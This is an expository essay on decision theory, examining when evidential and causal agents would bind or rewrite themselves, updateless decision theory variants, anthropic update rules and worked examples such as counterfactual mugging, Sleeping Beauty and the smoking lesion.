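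Beauty could avoid the loss by refusing to treat her choice in one room as evidence about her choice in the other. Conitzer thinks this is unreasonable. If we see Kim being kind to someone on her left, we also expect her to be kind to people on her right, unless we know of a relevant difference. We could even suppose that brain scans have shown Beauty that the colour of a room doesn't affect her decisions.

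Memory loss isn't essential either. Conitzer replaces Beauty with two people who have the same psychology and share a bank account, one waking in the white rooms and the other in the black, and they lose money in the same way. He considers the case a serious problem for EDT. It also gives an agent that can bind itself another reason to do so, since committing on Sunday to buy only the Sunday ticket is worth 3, and neither update rule makes the commitment unnecessary.

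*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) suggests that AI systems and teams instead judge each possible change of action by its effect on expected utility, as calculated before the game began. An agent that did this would refuse the tickets in coloured rooms, but it would do so by not letting what it has seen affect its valuation, which is most of what an agent would bind itself to do by self-modifying.

### Should beliefs fit the decision rule?

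DiGiovanni thinks it would be backwards for EDT agents to give up SIA on the grounds that it leads them into losses. On that approach, someone unsure whether EDT or CDT is correct would have to adjust their probability of heads according to how much they trust each theory. They would also have to adjust it for how selfish they are, since double counting only arises for agents that care about their copies. DiGiovanni knows of no other case in which we let our values determine what we believe about a coin.

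He also offers a case in which minimal SSA goes wrong. Ten people sit in separate cubicles, and God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God puts a red jacket on one of them, chosen at random. If it lands tails, God puts red jackets on all ten. Everyone in a red jacket can take a bet that wins $1 + C on heads and loses $1 on tails.

Suppose you care only about your own money and C is $5. You see that you have a red jacket. By minimal SSA, heads is still 50% likely, because someone was going to have a red jacket either way. The bet is then worth ½ × $6 − ½ × $1 = $2.50, so you accept. But beforehand you had only a 5% chance of winning $6 and a 50% chance of losing $1, for an expected value of −$0.20, so you would have paid up to 20 cents to bind yourself to refuse. By SIA, the chance of heads is 1/11 and the bet is worth about −$0.36, so you refuse without binding yourself.

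The update rule that makes binding unnecessary is therefore SIA for this selfish agent and minimal SSA for an agent that cares equally about everyone in its position. This supports DiGiovanni's complaint, because an agent that chose its beliefs for their betting results would need to change them whenever it changed how much it cared about others. Binding is a more direct remedy, since it lets the agent avoid the losses while keeping the beliefs it thinks the evidence supports, provided it can bind itself early enough. When it can't, DiGiovanni would accept the losses, because he sees no reason to choose from a standpoint one no longer occupies.

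### The parallel question for causal agents

Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT agents could, in general, reach the best policy by changing their beliefs about where they are. They start with the ordinary Newcomb's problem and a predictor that is right 75% of the time. The predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box at random, and on tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes only that box. The agent therefore chooses once after heads and twice after tails (once in the simulation), which puts it in Sleeping Beauty's position.

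A thirder gives itself a 1/3 chance of being the simulation, and a halfer gives itself 1/4. A CDT agent that thirds then favours one box by

⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000 = $332,667

The agent makes this choice 1.5 times on average, and 1.5 × $332,667 is $499,000, which is exactly the advantage of one-boxing as judged beforehand. A halfer would calculate a gain of $249,250 per choice, which still favors one-boxing. But if the visible box held $400,000, one-boxing would be better beforehand by $100,000, and a CDT agent would still take one box if it were a thirder but would take both if it were a halfer.

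The agent's influence need not depend on literal simulations. Cooper and colleagues show that if the forecast varies continuously with how likely the agent is to choose each act, a series of models with simulations can approximate the problem arbitrarily closely. If the forecast varies smoothly, the agent can use a rule for self-locating beliefs that makes the ex ante optimal policy acceptable to CDT. They also show that no reasonable rule always works when the forecast can jump, as it would if the predictor rewarded only agents that were completely certain to take one box.

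CDT may also find much worse policies acceptable. The game with L, R, X and Y also has an option C that pays nothing. A CDT agent that expects always to choose C, and to choose X if it gets that far, has no reason to switch, because changing any single choice would earn it nothing. An EDT agent changes both of its indistinguishable choices together, so it sees that mixing L and R would earn more. Tewolde and colleagues prove that, in general, a CDT agent under SIA would stick to every strategy that an EDT agent would stick to under minimal SSA, but not the other way round.

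### What is left for binding to do

How much an EDT agent still gains by rewriting itself depends partly on how it updates. If it uses minimal SSA and cares equally about all its instances, it can make the updateless choice without rewriting itself in the usual version of transparent Newcomb, in counterfactual mugging and in the termite case, provided the predictor simulates it. If it uses SIA, it may still pay when it receives the letter in the termite case, and it has new reasons to bind itself in cases such as Sleeping Beauty, which involve no predictor.

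Even the better-placed agent relies on not knowing how the predictor works. In the mugging, it pays on tails if it thinks there is more than a 1% chance that Omega used a simulation. If Omega proves that it used a brain scan instead, the agent keeps its $100, and an Omega that foresaw this would have given it nothing on heads. An agent that expects to meet Omega tomorrow, and thinks there is a 5% chance that Omega will show it such a proof, would therefore pay up to $247.50 today to bind itself to paying.

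## What the agent would turn itself into

An EDT agent that binds itself compares policies by what it believes at that moment. This also determines what it would become if it could rewrite itself completely. Let e_t be everything it has observed by time t. The value it gives to a policy π for the rest of its life is

V_t(π) = Σ_w P(w | the agent binds itself to π at t, e_t) U(w)

The agent's best successor follows the policy with the highest V_t. This is the formula for updateless EDT, with the agent's beliefs at t in place of the fixed prior P₀. The agent compares policies only once, at t, using beliefs that already include what it learned earlier. An EDT agent that rewrites itself at t therefore becomes updateless about everything it learns after t but keeps every update it made before t.

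### A coin already seen and a coin still to come

Suppose two Omegas each offer an agent a counterfactual mugging. Each asks for $100 if its coin lands tails, and gives $10,000 if it lands heads and the agent would have paid on tails. The agent has seen the first coin land tails and must soon pay or refuse. The second Omega hasn't tossed its coin yet. There are no other branches in which either coin lands differently. The agent can now bind itself to any of four policies.

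| Policy | Value by the agent's present beliefs | Value by its beliefs before either toss |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both Omegas | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only the first | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Pay only the second | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Pay both | $4,850 | $9,900 |

The agent binds itself to pay the second Omega but refuses to pay the first. An agent that had been updateless since before both tosses would pay both Omegas.

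If the only rewrite on offer made the agent updateless by its original prior, it would still accept, because paying both Omegas is worth $4,850 more to it than staying as it is. But it would decline if it had already seen fifty coins land tails and fifty Omegas were waiting to be paid, because the rewrite would then be worth $4,950 − $5,000 = −$50.

The cut-off depends on what the agent knows, not on when the coin landed. If the second Omega tossed its coin last year and hid the result, binding is still worth $4,950. Partial knowledge lowers the value gradually. If a hint raises the chance of tails to 90%, binding is worth 0.1 × $10,000 − 0.9 × $100 = $910, and stays worthwhile until tails is about 99% likely.

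Evidence that arrives after the agent has bound itself can still affect what it does. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) describe a mugging with a coin of unknown bias, in which the agent may have to pay $10 and may win $100. Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. Suppose these suggest that the losing result is 95% likely. If Omega forecasts what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the best policy is to refuse, since paying is worth 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50. If Omega instead bases the reward on how likely the agent was to pay overall, across every set of practice tosses it could have seen, the best policy is to ignore the tosses and pay. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport conclude that an updateless agent should use a piece of information exactly when the predictor uses it in its forecast.

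An agent that binds itself before the practice tosses follows this advice. An agent that can first bind itself only after the tosses refuses under both kinds of forecast, because it already believes it will probably lose.

DiGiovanni endorses this cut-off in a discussion under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. He recommends becoming updateless with respect to "the prior you have at the time of the modification" and keeping any inferences made before then. He thinks the only reason to stop updating is that one expects to benefit from it later, which doesn't apply to information one already has.

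The same goes for beliefs about where one is. If Sleeping Beauty uses SIA and rewrites herself on Sunday, her successor turns down the losing bet when she wakes. If her first chance comes after she wakes, she already thinks tails is twice as likely as heads, so her successor accepts the bet. DiGiovanni adds that such information is common. An agent learns something about which hypothesis is true whenever it finds it has a feature that is more common among observers under one hypothesis than under another.

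### The successor of a causal agent

A CDT agent also chooses its successor using its beliefs at the time, but it considers only what the change will cause. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* concludes that a CDT agent at time t would rewrite itself to always take the actions that look best given the causal relationships it sees at t.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent has a chance to rewrite itself before someone copies it. Each copy then has another chance to rewrite itself before the two play a prisoner's dilemma. A CDT agent uses the first chance to make itself cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change. If it misses that chance, neither copy takes the second, since each regards the other's choice as beyond its influence. An EDT agent cooperates with its copy anyway, so it doesn't need to rewrite itself.

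Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, add a contract to the ordinary Newcomb's problem. The agent can pay $300,000 to sign the contract, which fines it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A CDT agent signs if the predictor hasn't yet made its forecast, because signing will cause the predictor to fill the opaque box. After the forecast, a CDT agent doesn't sign and takes both boxes. An EDT agent never signs, because it would take one box anyway.

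In transparent Newcomb, where both kinds of agent have something to gain by binding, the timing matters in a different way:

| When the chance to bind comes | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast | binds | binds |
| After the forecast, before seeing the boxes | declines | binds |
| After seeing the large box full | declines | declines |

If the predictor acted before the agent was born, the second row covers the agent's whole life until it looks. That row assumes that binding is evidence of what the predictor forecast.

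*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* shows how someone could exploit the fact that a CDT agent's successor ignores such evidence. In the *Retro Blackmail* problem, an honest researcher has the agent's original source code and a virus that would cost the agent and the researcher $150 million each. The agent can stop the virus by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. The agent gets a chance to rewrite itself before the researcher decides.

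A CDT agent won't modify itself to refuse payment. The researcher's forecast is based on the agent's original code, so nothing the agent does now can affect it, and if the virus comes, refusing costs $50 million more than paying. If the agent is sure that the researcher has forecast payment, it would even give up $49 million to avoid being made to refuse. Its successor would do no better, because it would also treat forecasts based on the original code as beyond its influence.

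The paper adds only that EDT is unstable "for similar reasons". This is true, since an EDT agent's standards also change over time, but it would turn itself into a different agent than a CDT agent would. If an EDT agent rewrites itself to refuse, this is evidence that the researcher, reading the original code, foresaw it. The agent therefore expects to lose $100 million if it stays unbound and nothing if it binds itself. It would accept the rewrite that the CDT agent pays to avoid, provided the offer comes before it learns that the virus is out.

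When an agent binds itself, its choice is evidence about what other agents do if their choices are correlated with its own at that time, and the agent may be unsure which agents those are. Finnveden argues that the successor would keep gathering evidence about this and would change whom it tries to benefit as it learned more.

### Contracts, complete policies and standing rules

The best policy doesn't determine the successor's internal design. The simplest design is a set of separate commitments, one for each problem the agent foresees. Meacham defines these as *partial strategies*, which fix the agent's choice in some decision problems and leave the rest open. An agent that expects only Omega's coin needs just one commitment. This takes little effort, but it doesn't help an agent that meets a predictor it didn't foresee.

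The other extreme is what Meacham calls a *comprehensive strategy*, which assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. No real agent could write one out. After twenty yes-or-no observations, there are more than a million possible histories. If the agent then chooses between two acts, the number of possible policies has over 300,000 digits.

Instead of listing contracts, the agent can adopt a standing rule. It stores its beliefs at t and resolves that, whenever it faces a choice, it will do what it would have bound itself at t to do. It has to work out only the cases that arise, and it can do so later, perhaps with more computing power. The rule also covers problems the agent didn't foresee. If the agent thinks it has a 1% chance of meeting an unforeseen offer as valuable as Omega's, the rule is worth $49.50 more to it than a list of contracts.

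The wording of the rule matters. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased before the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. The experimenter tells the agent when it is making the second choice, so the two situations look different and the policy must specify a choice for each.

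Suppose the agent uses its original beliefs but considers only which button is best to press now. If it thinks the other choice is red with a probability above two thirds, whatever it does now, it presses red and may end up with $5. If it instead considers which pair of choices is best, it presses green both times. Wei Dai's first version of updateless decision theory, UDT 1.0, chooses one entry of the policy at a time. He corrected this in UDT 1.1, which chooses the whole policy at once. A standing rule therefore has to refer to the policy the agent would have chosen, since the entry that looks best on its own may differ from the one in that policy. Separate contracts have the same problem if the agent signs them one by one without considering how they fit together.

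### Gaining computing power

An agent can learn by calculating as well as by observing. Suppose Omega uses a remote digit of π instead of a coin and asks for $100 if the digit is odd. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit thinks odd and even are equally likely, and values binding at $4,950. Once it has worked out that the digit is odd, it values binding at −$100.

This makes updatelessness hard to define. An updateless agent is supposed to set aside what it learns when it chooses a policy, but choosing takes calculation, and the agent might calculate the digit along the way. Scott Garrabrant, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, proposed giving the part of the agent that chooses the policy only a small, fixed amount of computing power. The agent treats anything it can't work out within that limit as something it will observe later. The policy then specifies what to do for each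 possible result of the harder calculations, so it amounts to a program for the agent to run once it has more computing power.

An agent that can rewrite itself and gains computing power over time chooses, while it is still weak, the program it will run when it is strong. Garrabrant points out that this is what people mean by building a successor, and he claims that updatelessness about calculation and the "son of" construction are therefore the same thing. If the weak agent follows EDT, its successor is the updateless version of EDT.

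The claim fits the cut-off, because the successor is updateless only from the weak agent's starting point. Whatever the weak agent had already observed or calculated remains in its beliefs. Wei Dai replied that the starting point is hard to choose. If the agent commits after too little calculation, its probabilities may be so poor that it picks a terrible policy, but if it calculates for too long, it may learn facts that weaken its bargaining position with others.

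### Would the successor still reason evidentially?

An EDT agent uses evidential reasoning to choose its successor, but the successor needn't reason that way itself. The agent would adopt a causal rule if its expected utility were highest conditional on doing so. One clear reason against adopting such a rule is that even updateless CDT defects against an existing copy. The remaining question is whether other cases favour the causal rule.

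The traditional candidate is the *smoking lesion*, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking, while smoking itself is harmless. Smoking is evidence of the lesion, so EDT seems to advise against a harmless pleasure. In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Demski objects that the problem is inconsistent. If people with the lesion follow EDT, they don't smoke, so smoking isn't evidence of the lesion. He then tries to build a stronger version in which updatelessness doesn't help either.

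Half the robots are smoke-lovers, which gain 10 units of utility from smoking, and the other half lose 1 unit from it. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers and destroys every one of them, whether or not it smokes. Each robot values its own destruction at −100. A robot uses its utilities to compare acts but has no beliefs about those utilities, so it can discover its type only from what it does. Each robot also occasionally acts at random.

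If the robots smoked only at random, smoking would be no evidence of a robot's type, so the smoke-lovers would start to smoke. If all the smoke-lovers smoked and no others did, smoking would be near-certain evidence of destruction, so they would stop. They therefore settle at a rate in between, which one reader calculated to be 1.5 times the rate from random action alone. At that rate, 60% of the robots that smoke are smoke-lovers, so a smoke-lover values smoking at 10 − 60 = −50. About half the robots that don't smoke are smoke-lovers, so it values abstaining at about −50 too.

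If the robots act at random 1% of the time, smoke-lovers smoke only 1.5% of the time, so they give up nearly all the pleasure of smoking, and the hunter destroys them anyway. CDT smoke-lovers would smoke, because smoking doesn't put them on the list.

Choosing a policy doesn't change this. The robot has made no observation it could set aside, and committing to smoke is as much evidence of its type as smoking is. An EDT robot therefore gains nothing by binding itself.

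Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher on the theory of agents, replied that this depends on what kinds of successor the robots can build. If a robot can build one that looks up the robot's true utilities, Kosoy thought there would be an equilibrium in which both types turn themselves into CDT agents. Since every robot would make the same change, no one could infer a robot's type from it.

Kosoy accepted the reply that the second type of robot, which dislikes smoking, wouldn't make the change. Such a robot doesn't know that it dislikes smoking, so it thinks there is a 50% chance that its causal successor would smoke. By its own utilities, it expects to lose half a unit. A smoke-lover, by the same reasoning, expects to gain 5 units. Only smoke-lovers want to make the change, so making it becomes evidence of being one, and the original problem returns.

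A better reply is that the robots' calculations are inconsistent. Another reader constructed a case with the same ignorance in which CDT does worse. In this case, the robots no longer care about survival. A smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking if the hunter is going to destroy it and loses 90 if not, while the other type always loses 100 from smoking. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that the other type would never smoke, so if it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover and the hunter will destroy it. It therefore values smoking at 10 and smokes. A CDT smoke-lover keeps its 50% estimate of being a smoke-lover, values smoking at 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 90 = −40, and abstains.

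According to this reader, the robots calculate probabilities without taking their own utilities into account, then multiply those probabilities by the same utilities, even though they don't know what those utilities are. If a robot instead used each type's utilities for the case in which it is that type, both types would get the same answer, and their choices would no longer be evidence of their type. In Demski's original case, both would find smoking better by 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 units.

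Demski calls these robots badly designed. They give an EDT agent little reason to build a causal successor if the agent knows what it wants. MacDermott and colleagues similarly think that updateless EDT departs from functional decision theory, its main non-evidential rival, only in problems that philosophers doubt are well-defined, such as the smoking lesion.

### Formal models

Everitt and colleagues found two ways to extend EDT to agents that act and observe repeatedly. An *action-evidential* agent treats only its next act as evidence about what it will observe next. A *policy-evidential* agent also treats everything it would do later as evidence.

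Policy-evidential and action-evidential agents can disagree. In one example, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and the agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. The agent may later meet a kitten, and it knows that it wouldn't pet the kitten. A policy-evidential agent takes this as a sign that it is healthy and skips the doctor. An action-evidential agent doesn't count the sign until it meets the kitten, so it goes to the doctor.

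Choosing by whole policies doesn't make an agent updateless. Both of these agents condition on everything they have seen, so they take both boxes once they know what the boxes contain. Everitt and colleagues also require a policy to be *time consistent*, meaning that each act must still look best when the agent comes to perform it. In their example, an agent's plan to do something wildly out of character if it rains would be evidence against rain. The agent can't adopt this plan because it wouldn't carry it out on a rainy day.

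If a policy-evidential agent can bind itself at t to the remaining policy with the highest value, it can choose that policy even if the later acts will not look best when it has to perform them. Its choice then has the same form as the successor's formula V_t.

MacDermott and colleagues express updatelessness with a causal graph that has a separate node for the agent's decision rule. In transparent Newcomb, arrows run from this node to both the forecast and the act. Ordinary EDT conditions on the act and on what the agent sees. Updateless EDT conditions on the rule alone and chooses the rule d that maximizes

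E[U | rule = d]

The rule is evidence about the forecast, so the agent leaves the small box. The successor of an EDT agent lies between these two. It maximizes

E[U | rule = d, observations up to t]

and leaves out whatever it observes later. The expression is the same as for updateless EDT if the agent rewrites itself before it has observed anything.

Demski and colleagues asked whether an updateless agent would want to rewrite itself again. In their model, rewriting is an act that forces certain entries in the agent's policy. Their main assumption, *fairness*, is that two policies leading to the same outward behaviour have the same expected utility, even if only one of them involves rewriting. Given fairness, they prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves rewriting, because another policy always produces the same behaviour without rewriting and has the same expected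 utility.

They don't find this result very satisfying, because the agent settles everything in a single choice and never has to trust a later one. A realistic agent would have to work out some of its choices as it went along. UDT 1.0 comes closer to this, and they prove a similar result for it under stronger assumptions. One is that the agent expects its separate choices to fit together, which rules out the trap with the two buttons. Another is that the agent correctly estimates the value of its future choices without knowing what those choices will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

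The proofs don't carry over to ordinary EDT, because an EDT agent will judge its later acts by different probabilities from the ones it uses now. The successor always uses the beliefs the original agent had at t, so under these assumptions the successor has no reason to rewrite itself again.

The fairness assumption is harder to justify for the first rewrite. It implies that an agent that rewrites itself to leave the small box does as well as one that was always disposed to leave it. This is false if the predictor's forecast is unconnected to whether the agent would rewrite itself, and an EDT agent that knew this would keep its old rule for that predictor.

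## What could keep it short of full updatelessness

The case for going all the way is short. However an unbound agent will respond to each observation it might make, those responses together make up a policy. Call it π_u. If the agent can bind itself to any policy, it can bind itself to this one, so

max_π V(bind to π) ≥ V(bind to π_u) = V(stay unbound)

The agent therefore can't lose, by its present beliefs, if it commits to the best complete policy, and it gains if it expects to meet someone like Omega. A successor that stays free to change its mind is also following one of the available policies, so it can match the best one but can't beat it.

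This argument makes several assumptions. The agent's beliefs have to cover everything that might happen. Binding has to use up nothing the agent values, and the agent has to be able to find the best policy. The equality holds only if binding is not itself good or bad news. The agent's values have to fit into a utility U(w) for each world that stays the same whatever the agent sees. The agent also has to have a single set of beliefs and utilities. If any of these assumptions is false, the agent may have reason to stop short of full updatelessness.

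### A coin with two tails

Suppose Omega will play 1,000 rounds of counterfactual mugging with a coin that the agent has never examined. The agent assumes the coin is fair, and it has never occurred to the agent that both sides might be tails. It binds itself to pay whenever the coin lands tails, and values this commitment at $4,950 a round.

The first twenty tosses all land tails, and the agent now thinks of the possibility that the coin has two tails. It decides that it should have given this possibility a 1% chance from the start. Would it have been better to bind itself to a policy that let it stop paying at this point?

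| Probabilities used | Worth of being able to stop after twenty straight tails |
|---|---|
| Those it had when it bound itself (the coin is certainly fair) | −$4.63 |
| Those it now thinks it should have had (1% chance of two tails) | $975 |

A fair coin lands tails twenty times in a row about once in a million tries. Stopping then gives up 980 rounds worth $4,950 each, which is a loss of $4.63 when averaged over all tries. If the coin has two tails, stopping saves 980 payments of $100, and a 1% chance of saving that $98,000 is worth $980.

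So the fixed policy does worse by the agent's later probabilities and slightly better by its earlier ones. The agent calculated correctly when it bound itself, but its beliefs left out the two-tailed coin. If it had given that coin a chance of even 1 in 21,000, it would have written the exception into its policy. An agent that only suspects it is overlooking something can't describe the case well enough to write an exception, so it can only leave its successor some room to decide.

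### Open-minded updatelessness

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, describe a successor with room to revise its plan. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores new ideas and keeps to its plan. When an *open-minded* one thinks of a new possibility, it works out what prior it should have had at the outset. Then, from the policies consistent with its past actions, it follows the one that would have been best by that prior.

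This differs from ordinary updating. With the two-tailed coin, the open-minded agent doesn't treat the twenty tails as evidence and recalculate its chances. It goes back to 99% fair and 1% two-tailed, and asks when a policy chosen then would have stopped. After n straight tails, paying in the next round adds

0.99 × 2⁻ⁿ × $4,950 − 0.01 × $100

to the policy's value. This is positive up to n = 12, so the agent should have stopped after thirteen tails, and it stops now. If it had thought of the two-tailed coin before the first toss, it would still have paid in the first thirteen rounds.

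Macé and colleagues use the example of a game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Alice's opponent moves first but can foresee her policy. She gets 0 if only he swerves, −1 if only she does, and −10 if they crash. A normal opponent swerves if he foresees that she will drive on whatever he does, so she binds herself to drive on. But some opponents are crazy and never swerve. If the chance of facing one is c, always driving on gives her −10c on average, while swerving whenever he drives on gives her −1, so swerving is better when c is above 10%.

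Alice doesn't think of crazy opponents until she sees one coming. If she is closed-minded, she drives on. If she is open-minded, she might decide that she should have given crazy opponents a 50% chance. Driving on would then have an expected value of −5, so she would swerve.

A normal opponent can take advantage of this. He deliberately drives on, which gives Alice the idea that he might be crazy, so she swerves and gets −1, where a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that in general an agent can't both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be safe from this kind of manipulation. They prefer following the best policy, which seems right if expected value was the reason for becoming updateless.

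In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, one reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. The reply was that the agent gives up nothing when judged by the prior it now thinks it should have had. But an EDT agent choosing its successor doesn't have that prior yet. It has reason to build an open-minded successor only if it expects its later ideas about the prior to be better than its present ones, and it might not if, for instance, it expects to pick up beliefs it would now reject. It might also prefer a successor with a fixed policy because other agents can simulate one more easily, which makes the commitment more effective. An agent that fears a rival will commit first can also be pushed to bind itself while it still knows very little.

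### Trusting the prior

A prior can include every possibility and still weight them badly. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) describes an agent whose prior gives some chance to living in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards there reward anyone whose policy is to behave updatefully. If the chance is one in a million and the reward is $10 billion, that policy is worth $10,000 in expectation, more than the $4,950 from paying Omega. An updateless agent with this prior therefore refuses to pay Omega, even if it has lived on Earth for decades without seeing a lizard.

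An EDT agent that rewrites itself after learning that it is on Earth avoids this, because its successor keeps what the agent already knew. The lizards matter to an agent that binds itself very early or returns to its original prior.

Wei Dai doubted that the trouble had much to do with updatelessness. An agent that updates normally might believe that God rewards people after death for never eating apples, and so never eat one. He thought that the prior was unreasonable in both cases, and that working out what our priors should be is a task for philosophy. Demski replied, in the comments on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, that updateless agents face the lizard problem as well as the apple problem. The cases differ because nothing the agent sees in life is evidence about the reward for avoiding apples, whereas ordinary observation rules out Lizard World. Only the updateless agent keeps letting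 a possibility it has ruled out determine what it does.

A defender of full updatelessness can say that an agent must trust its own prior, since that is its best description of the world. Demski accepts this only for rival beliefs that the agent can write out in full. For example, Alice can think that Bob's beliefs are more accurate than hers without knowing what they are, and she can think the same of her own later beliefs. The defender can reply that Alice should treat her later beliefs as another observation and include a response to them in her policy. This answers the objection in principle, but Alice may lack the computing power to consider every way her later beliefs could turn out.

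### Partly updateless agents

Demski also describes an Omega that comes back every week with the result of the *same* toss. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks for $100 each time. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 in every week in which the agent would have paid on tails. An updateless agent pays forever. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, after paying $10,000 for the sake of a world that never existed. Others don't feel this way, and one reader compared the case to a single mugging with a recurring payment.

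Demski suggests a possible compromise: an agent that acts on out-of-date beliefs but eventually catches up with any particular fact. Suppose that in week t it uses the beliefs it had in week t/2, and that it learns the result in week 10. It then pays for ten weeks and refuses from week 20. By its beliefs before the toss, paying for those ten weeks is worth $49,500, and each week of refusing loses $4,950. An EDT agent that trusted those beliefs would therefore choose a successor that never caught up. Demski uses the example to show how completely an updateless agent can fail to learn, and doesn't claim that rationality requires catching up.

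Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on these questions, claims that only complete updatelessness is *dynamically stable*, meaning that the agent never wants to bind its later self. If an agent would update on some fact, someone could offer it a counterfactual mugging about that fact, and the agent would want to commit before learning it. There are infinitely many partial versions between full updating and none, which update on some kinds of information and not on others. They don't form a single scale, since one agent might update on coins but not on the digits of π, while another might do the reverse.

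Soto's claim concerns stability against every possible problem. A partly updateless agent can be stable in a world where nobody's treatment of it depends on how it uses the facts it updates on, but it can't always know that it lives in such a world. Soto argues that there is no general way to tell in advance which updates are safe, because someone could punish any of them. When Demski suggested paying Omega on some visits and not on others, Soto replied that on any one visit the agent must still choose between the benefit of using what it knows and the benefit of ignoring it. Demski saw no conflict between the two views.

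### Letting hypotheses bargain

Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025) offers a more definite compromise. In its main example, people build a powerful AI while thinking their true values are equally likely to favour rainbows or puppies. The AI can find out which within three seconds of being switched on. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The wrong choice is worth nothing.

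In one version, each set of values applies only to the world in which it is the true one. In the second, each applies equally to what the AI would have done in the other world. Demski calls these values "nosy neighbors".

| Policy | Expected value, ordinary values | Expected value, nosy values |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Find out, then make what people value | 95 | 95 |

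With nosy values, an updateless AI makes rainbows without checking what people value. If people in fact value puppies, they get nothing they want, even though the AI could have found this out in three seconds.

Demski's remedy is to treat the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the AI does what an updateful agent would do. Otherwise it picks the policy that maximizes the product of their gains over that fallback. With nosy values, finding out which hypothesis is true already gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. Always making rainbows would raise the first to 200 but cut the second to zero, so there is no deal and the AI finds out which is true.

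By the original even odds, this gives up 5 units. One reader argued that if which world is real doesn't matter under either set of values, the AI should just make rainbows. Demski replied that the odds express people's uncertainty about what they truly value, and that his method guarantees a better result by those true values, whichever they are, than ignoring one set altogether. An EDT agent that fully trusts its odds will agree with the reader, while one that doesn't will find Demski's method appealing.

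When the method is applied to counterfactual mugging, with heads and tails as the parties, the agent refuses to pay. Paying costs the tails side $100 and brings it nothing, as Demski had already noted in 2024. If a second Omega uses the same coin but asks for money on heads and rewards on tails, paying both Omegas gains each side $9,900, so the agent pays both. The agent therefore makes trades among its possible selves but no one-way transfers. The method breaks down when any gain under one hypothesis is an equal loss under another, because the product of gains is then never positive.

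### What binding costs

A contract for Omega's coin is worth $4,950 in expectation, so the cost of binding rarely matters. A complete rewrite is harder to justify. If the agent can already sign contracts for the problems it foresees, the rewrite adds only protection against the ones it doesn't, which was worth $49.50 when the chance of an unforeseen offer like Omega's was 1%. If the rewrite also has a 1% chance of introducing a fault that costs $10,000, the expected damage is $100, which exceeds the benefit, so the agent signs the contract and doesn't rewrite itself.

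In theory, an agent loses nothing by binding itself irreversibly, because a complete policy already specifies what to do after every possible discovery. Irreversibility becomes a disadvantage when the agent can't work out such a policy, because its less informed self then makes crude choices for its better informed later self. Waiting helps if the agent can see the problem coming. Binding itself a minute before Omega's toss works as well as doing so a year earlier, provided Omega's forecast takes the later binding into account, and the agent may learn something useful in the meantime.

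Paul Christiano was cautious for another reason. He thought an agent's decisions are related in complicated ways to those of its past and future copies, so it was unclear whether the agent should rewrite itself to prevent its values from changing unless it had to give up very little to do so.

An agent that is free to rewrite itself can also do it badly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that get between 0 and 1 units of utility at each step and discount the future. Earlier work had proved that the option to self-modify does no harm to a perfectly rational agent. They consider one whose choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. If it multiplies utility by γ for each step of delay, then after t steps of possible self-modification its worst-case loss is

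min(ε / γᵗ⁻¹, 1 / (1 − γ))

With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the loss could reach about 1 by step 45. By step 67 it could be 10, which is everything the agent could have gained from then on. Because of discounting, a loss of 10 that is 66 steps ahead counts as slightly less than 0.01 today, so an agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may accept a rewrite that causes it.

Mistaken beliefs don't compound in this way. If an agent always takes the act that is best according to its slightly wrong beliefs, the corresponding limit is about 1.65, however long it runs. These are worst cases, and the model contains no predictors, so it covers the risks of self-modification but none of the gains. It still counts against giving an error-prone agent a general power to rewrite itself when a contract would be enough.

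### When binding is bad news

An EDT agent judges a commitment by everything that making it would indicate. Suppose a benefactor dislikes people who tie their own hands. Yesterday she put $10,000 in the agent's account if she forecast that it wouldn't bind itself today, and her forecasts are right 99% of the time. Tomorrow the agent will meet Omega, and today it can bind itself to pay. Then

V(bind) = $4,950 + 0.01 × $10,000 = $5,050

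V(stay unbound) = 0.99 × $10,000 = $9,900

The EDT agent declines to bind itself, although the commitment is free and would work as intended. Committing to a different policy wouldn't help, because the benefactor objects to any binding. Even binding itself to do what it would have done anyway would cost the agent an expected $9,800. A CDT agent would sign, since signing can't change whether the money is already in the account. The EDT agent declines as long as the benefactor's forecast is more than 74.75% accurate. If it can bind itself tomorrow instead, after the period the forecast covers but before the toss, it should wait until then, for an expected $14,850.

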